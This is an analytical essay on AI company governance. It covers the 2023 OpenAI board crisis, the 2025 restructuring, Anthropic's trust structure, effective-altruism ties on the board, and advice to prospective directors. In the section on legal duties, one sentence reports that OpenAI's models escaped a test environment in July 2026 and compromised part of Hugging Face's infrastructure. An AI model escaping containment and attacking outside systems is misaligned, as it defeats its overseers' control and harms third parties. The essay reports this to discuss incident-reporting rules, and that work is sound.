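
### Can a company govern itself?

Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as they argued in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself well while developing advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a board whose task was to uphold it. They therefore called on governments to start regulating (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's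 board*). Mashable quotes them as saying that without outside oversight, self-regulation would be unenforceable even with the best of intentions. They also recognised that bad rules could burden small companies or serve the large ones, according to Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman's Leadership* (2024).

Taylor and Summers, by then on OpenAI's board, replied in the same magazine within days, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They did not accept the two former board members' claims about events at OpenAI, and they defended Altman by citing the WilmerHale review and their own dealings with him. They also said they regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

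Even if Taylor and Summers were right about Altman, that would not answer the argument about self-governance, because a board that wrongly dismisses one chief executive may still be unable to remove another who should go. Their reply does give reason to doubt that November 2023 was a fair test. The old board had explained itself badly and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. A more careful board might have held out, so one defeat is weak evidence that every such board would lose.

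The profit motive explains much of Microsoft's behaviour and probably some of the staff's, but not Campbell's signature. A charity with no investors could face the same revolt if its employees trusted the chief executive more than the directors and had somewhere else to work. Still, Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand profit incentives is hard to dispute, because OpenAI's board gave way in less than a week despite unusually strong legal protection from investors.

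### OpenAI since the restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change, so OpenAI needed its consent. The restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and left Microsoft with a 27% stake. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the deal go ahead on conditions that preserved some of the charity's authority. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Those directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

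The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the foundation can replace that board if it refuses to do so. But the two boards have nearly the same members. As of May 2026 the foundation had eight directors, including Altman. Courthouse News reports that all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's board therefore adds only one person's independent judgement. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the foundation before March 2026. If there were none, its directors had to rely on the company for most of what they knew about it.

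A dismissal might be even harder to sustain now than in 2023. In August 2025 current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). That is almost six times the valuation in the sale that the 2023 crisis interrupted. The board also can no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 regardless.

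Some changes would help the board, though none would stop staff from leaving. OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, so it depends less on Microsoft. The directors include people with long experience of running large organisations, whom staff and investors might find easier to trust. If the directors dismissed Altman over safety, they could cite a condition that two attorneys general had agreed to, which is a firmer basis than their own reading of a charter.

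### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic has tried a different design, described in its filing to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly own its stock. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and public shareholders have almost no control.

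If Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, as boards normally can, then the trustees can have the chief executive removed by electing directors who will vote for it. Investors could not reverse the decision by voting those directors out. This protection is useful, but OpenAI's directors also had it when they were defeated. The three independent directors had no stake in the company either, and financial temptation was not the reason they lost.

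The founders' votes could make a dismissal harder to sustain. Altman had no block of votes in 2023. Anthropic's founders keep theirs until the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so dismissing one founder would not end their control. Trustees who removed Amodei could face co-founders who opposed the decision, still ran much of the company and held a majority on most other questions. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Anyone thinking of becoming a trustee should find out who can amend it and whether the founders' votes count toward an amendment.

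The trustees' best protection would be to know, before they acted, which founders and senior researchers would stay. They cannot learn this through their legal powers, so they would need to talk with those people regularly in ordinary times, when doing so does not look like the start of an attempt to remove the chief executive.

### Which of the legal duties now exist

Toner and McCauley wanted rules that would work even if a board lost this kind of fight. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* lists transparency requirements and incident tracking among their proposals. According to OODA Loop, Toner has since argued in a TED talk that AI companies should have to tell the public about the capabilities and risks of what they are building. She also called for audits and for incident reporting like that used for plane crashes.

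The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported to the office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that the scope of the duty is uncertain because it depends on how regulators interpret the definition of a serious incident.

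In the United States, these duties come from state law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). On a panel with Toner about recent incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate. OpenAI now also says voluntary commitments are not enough, and asks Congress for national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

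These duties would have helped the 2023 board with its information problem more than with its bargaining problem. An auditor could have told the directors whether a model had gone through its safety review, so they wouldn't have had to rely on Altman or Murati's screenshots. A published finding might also have persuaded some staff. But the staff could still have left for Microsoft, and the directors would still have needed enough of them to stay.

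## Choosing directors: ties to effective altruism, credibility and conflicts of interest

Whether staff stay after a board dismisses a chief executive depends partly on whose interests they think the directors serve. In November 2023 many people thought OpenAI's directors served the interests of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI risk.

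### A $30 million grant and a board seat

Effective altruism's link to OpenAI's board began with a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. If OpenAI received all $30 million, the grant made up about 23% of the $130.5 million that donors gave the charity. Under the same arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined the board and shared oversight of safety and governance work with one other director.

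Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and for more work on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that closeness to a leading AI company would make safety research more respectable.

The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2017 these ties were between a funder and an organisation it funded, but they became ties to a competitor of OpenAI in 2021, when the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

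Karnofsky left the board well before the crisis. Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat lapsed after the first three years, according to an EA Forum commenter who checked with the funder. McCauley joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Toner in 2021, according to Fortune. Other commenters understood that Toner was meant to replace Karnofsky. When OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever whether Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, he said he had "vague knowledge of that". Forum users often referred to an "EA faction" on the board, though one who used the phrase for all four directors who dismissed Altman added that it didn't really fit them.

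### Did an ideology dismiss Altman?

Directors who shared the movement's fears about AI were accused of removing a successful chief executive to slow the company down. Toner denied this within weeks, saying in an interview that the reason was a lack of trust in Altman (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Her deposition was consistent with that. She testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns and that the problem was "honesty and candor", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge.

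The votes also count against the accusation, because Toner and McCauley had only two of the four they needed. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and, according to court documents described in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, held about $4 billion of its vested shares. He testified that he had not dealt with either woman very often in 2023. D'Angelo ran a company that bought OpenAI's models. It is hard to see why either man would have risked so much for someone else's movement. Sutskever did worry about AI risk, but people can do that without being effective altruists.

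The directors lost trust in Altman largely over safety matters, though, so "trust, not safety" is a bit too neat. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that each of six incidents named by a lawyer had contributed to the decision. Four were about safety. Three of these concerned the reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the fourth was Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board. The other two incidents were the launch of ChatGPT and his alleged lie about Toner. The directors had not objected to a particular product or to the pace of research, but whether they could trust Altman on safety was a proper concern for this board. Their decision would have been easier to defend if they had said in public that Friday that they had lost trust in him largely over safety.

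### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published Decoding Intentions, a paper on how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are sincere. Its central idea is the "costly signal", a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if they don't follow through.

One of its three case studies compared AI companies. Researchers had liked OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks. But Toner and her co-authors thought it had done little to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They viewed Anthropic more favourably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, and they took this as a sign that it wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster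 from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype. That is too strong, since the paper says ChatGPT was intended to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview".

Altman was angry about the paper. In an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quotes, he said it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper, but later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

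Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and called the episode a normal boardroom debate. McCauley's deposition supports the allegation more firmly than Toner's word and unnamed sources did. McCauley agreed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. She knew firsthand what she had said about Toner, but presumably learned from a colleague what Altman had claimed.

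Sutskever, who voted with Toner a few weeks later, also disliked the paper. He remembered it as praising Anthropic, and thought it was a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

Honest criticism of the company could serve the charity's mission, but this paper did little for it. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the criticism before the crisis, and it gave Altman a reason to seek Toner's removal, which even Sutskever supported at one point. She could have left the case study to her co-authors, or shown the board a draft and explained why she wanted to publish it.

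The three independent directors could block any decision that needed a majority. Removing Toner would also have ended that power, because the three employees on the board could then have outvoted the remaining two.

### Conflict rules as a weapon

By Toner's account, Altman tried to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest before he tried to remove her. She testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered a product called Poe that gave people access to language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed to draw the line at companies that trained advanced models of their own, which Quora did not. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Toner concluded that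 Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had become a more active director.

Toner may have misjudged their motives, and a director who is also a customer does have a conflict of interest. But the episode shows why a board should agree on a standard for conflicts before it has a particular director in mind. Toner could then have answered Altman's email with a rule instead of an opinion about D'Angelo.

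The board was much less successful at adding people. It considered four AI safety researchers: Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed candidates with more of a start-up background, and contributed significantly to a deadlock. Another safety expert would have helped the board question what Altman told it. But Christiano had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemate, so appointing him would have made the "EA board" story easier to tell. Few people understood AI risk well in 2023, and many of them knew one another. A board that wants such expertise probably has to accept some of these ties, and should balance them with directors from outside that circle.

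Ties to the chief executive deserve the same scrutiny. Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board, and that Altman dropped the idea after the three independent directors objected. McCauley testified that she doubted Bret Taylor could be impartial about Altman. She recalled that Taylor had told D'Angelo, months before the crisis, that he had known Altman for a very long time. Taylor later oversaw the investigation into Altman.

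### The talks with Anthropic

On the weekend after they dismissed Altman, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Within days, TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023) reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly combining the companies, and that he had declined both.

Sutskever gave a fuller account under oath in 2025. He described a proposal to merge the two companies and have Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, but he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very soon afterwards. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. He confirmed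 at the trial in May 2026 that the talks had taken place, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Toner disputed this as soon as the deposition came out. She wrote that she "wasn't the one" who had made the call happen, and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the others had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, but also says he had identified her as suggesting the merger, which goes further than his testimony. In her own testimony, she called putting Amodei in charge "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*.

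Her two statements can both be true, because directors can consider an option without supporting it. Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to listen for enthusiasm. It is still unclear who made the first approach.

OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to connect Toner to Anthropic through Karnofsky. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had led, and he was married to Daniela Amodei, who was at Anthropic with her brother. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because it does not show that Toner stood to gain anything from a merger, and Karnofsky was no longer a director. But Toner had praised Anthropic in print only weeks earlier, and staff who already suspected the board's motives would have found it hard to believe that she was weighing the merger neutrally.

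The directors needed a new chief executive quickly, and Amodei had worked at OpenAI and cared about safety. The board could have asked D'Angelo to lead the talks and kept Toner out of any vote on a merger. Even so, handing OpenAI to a competitor would probably have made the revolt worse.

### The argument within the movement

After the crisis, people in and around the effective altruism movement argued at length on the EA Forum and LessWrong about what they should have done differently.

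Some said that EA had tried to "play politics". They argued that it gave Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, mostly avoided criticising him, and then dismissed him without warning. Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, the former director) had made part of this case in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), when Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was new. He reasoned that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, then the real benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

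The best reply is that Altman had given people unusual reasons to trust him. He helped design a structure in which the board could fire him, and he took no equity. As one forum commenter put it, the directors only ever had the power that Altman gave them. But OpenAI created the capped-profit company two years after the grant, so these reasons justify the directors' trust better than the funder's. The testimony has made it harder to defend trusting him for so long. If Toner's account of April 2023 is right, the independent directors had a clear warning seven months before they acted.

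Others thought that the directors did their duty and lost to a more skilled opponent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a series of widely read posts on the crisis, argued within days that it was a fight for control of the board and that Altman had started it. The depositions support much of this, since they describe attempts to remove two of the three independent directors within about seven months. They give less support to the idea that the directors fought as well as they could. Sutskever himself described a rushed process and unchecked secondhand claims. He also testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", which was a foreseeable danger rather than a brilliant move by Altman.

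A third group thought the movement should have criticised OpenAI openly and much earlier. One suggestion was to support the company only on the public condition that the movement's members, including those on the board, could criticise it. Another was a policy letting current and former employees speak freely, so that outsiders would have known why so many had left for Anthropic. Toner nearly lost her seat after publishing some mild criticism, which is the obvious objection to criticising openly. A public condition would have helped her, though, because Altman could not then have treated criticism as a breach of what he had agreed to.

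The testimony supports this view, at least for the ChatGPT launch. Toner said she was not surprised to learn of it from Twitter, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". If the directors had objected formally in 2022 and told staff, employees would have known about the problem a year before the dismissal, and the long-running complaint would not have looked sudden.

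The most sceptical view was that board seats at AI companies achieve little, and that the same people would do more good outside, criticising the companies and pressing for regulation. Even Karnofsky's defenders found it hard to say what would have gone differently without him, though this is true of most directors. The deadlock over new members strengthens the sceptics' case, because three independent directors together could not get one safety expert appointed.

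Still, outsiders could not have stopped the Hurd donation or dismissed Altman, even briefly. Toner and McCauley's call for regulation would also have been less persuasive from people who had never served on the board. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) introduced them as former directors, and they argued from "our experience" there. One seat on a poorly informed board probably does give a director little influence. It gives much more when colleagues are willing to act together and the board has its own sources of information.

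### Before taking a seat

A candidate should first find out who wants them on the board and why. If the chief executive proposed them, they should ask to meet the other directors alone, and ask how the last few directors left. They should also work out what money and friendships they could lose by voting against the chief executive. They should examine their ties to competitors in the same way. A candidate whose spouse or close friends work at a competitor should agree in writing which discussions to stay out of, and what happens if the tie becomes closer, as Karnofsky's did.

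These ties should be public. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the funder generally stopped publishing relationships in August 2017 and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. That may be reasonable for ordinary grants, but a director can help decide who runs a leading AI company. Opponents will find the director's ties anyway, and it is better for staff to hear about them from the director first.

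Directors need relevant experience as well as an understanding of AI risk to handle a dismissal. Sutskever blamed the board's inexperience for the rushed process, so at least one director should have experience of removing a chief executive or of a comparable crisis. If none does, a candidate for the board can ask it to recruit someone who does, and to hire a lawyer who works for the independent directors and not for the company.

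The job also requires time outside board meetings. Sutskever saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and said neither she nor Toner always attended in person. Karnofsky's plan to visit every week is a better model. Directors who know many employees can check a claim about the chief executive with several of them. They need a written right to talk to anyone at the company without going through the chief executive. Contacts outside the company also help. According to Toner, the board did not learn that Altman owned the startup fund until people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it worked.

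Candidates should settle their conditions for resigning before they join the board, while they can still refuse the seat. Good reasons to leave would include repeated false reports to the board, or a refusal to let directors see safety reviews. But resigning gives up a vote, and in November 2023 the board needed the votes of all four directors who wanted to remove Sam Altman. A director should therefore usually stay until their vote can no longer change anything, then leave. They should also negotiate the right to explain a resignation publicly, so that it can alert others to the problem.

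Candidates should also decide when they would vote to stop the company's work. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the journalist Casey Newton recalls asking Toner a version of this question, which she declined to answer. She may have had good reasons not to answer a reporter, but a director should know the answer and discuss it with colleagues before a crisis.

A funder that pays for a board seat should set a date for deciding whether the seat was worth the money. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Future funders could ask the same question and publish the answer, even if it is no.
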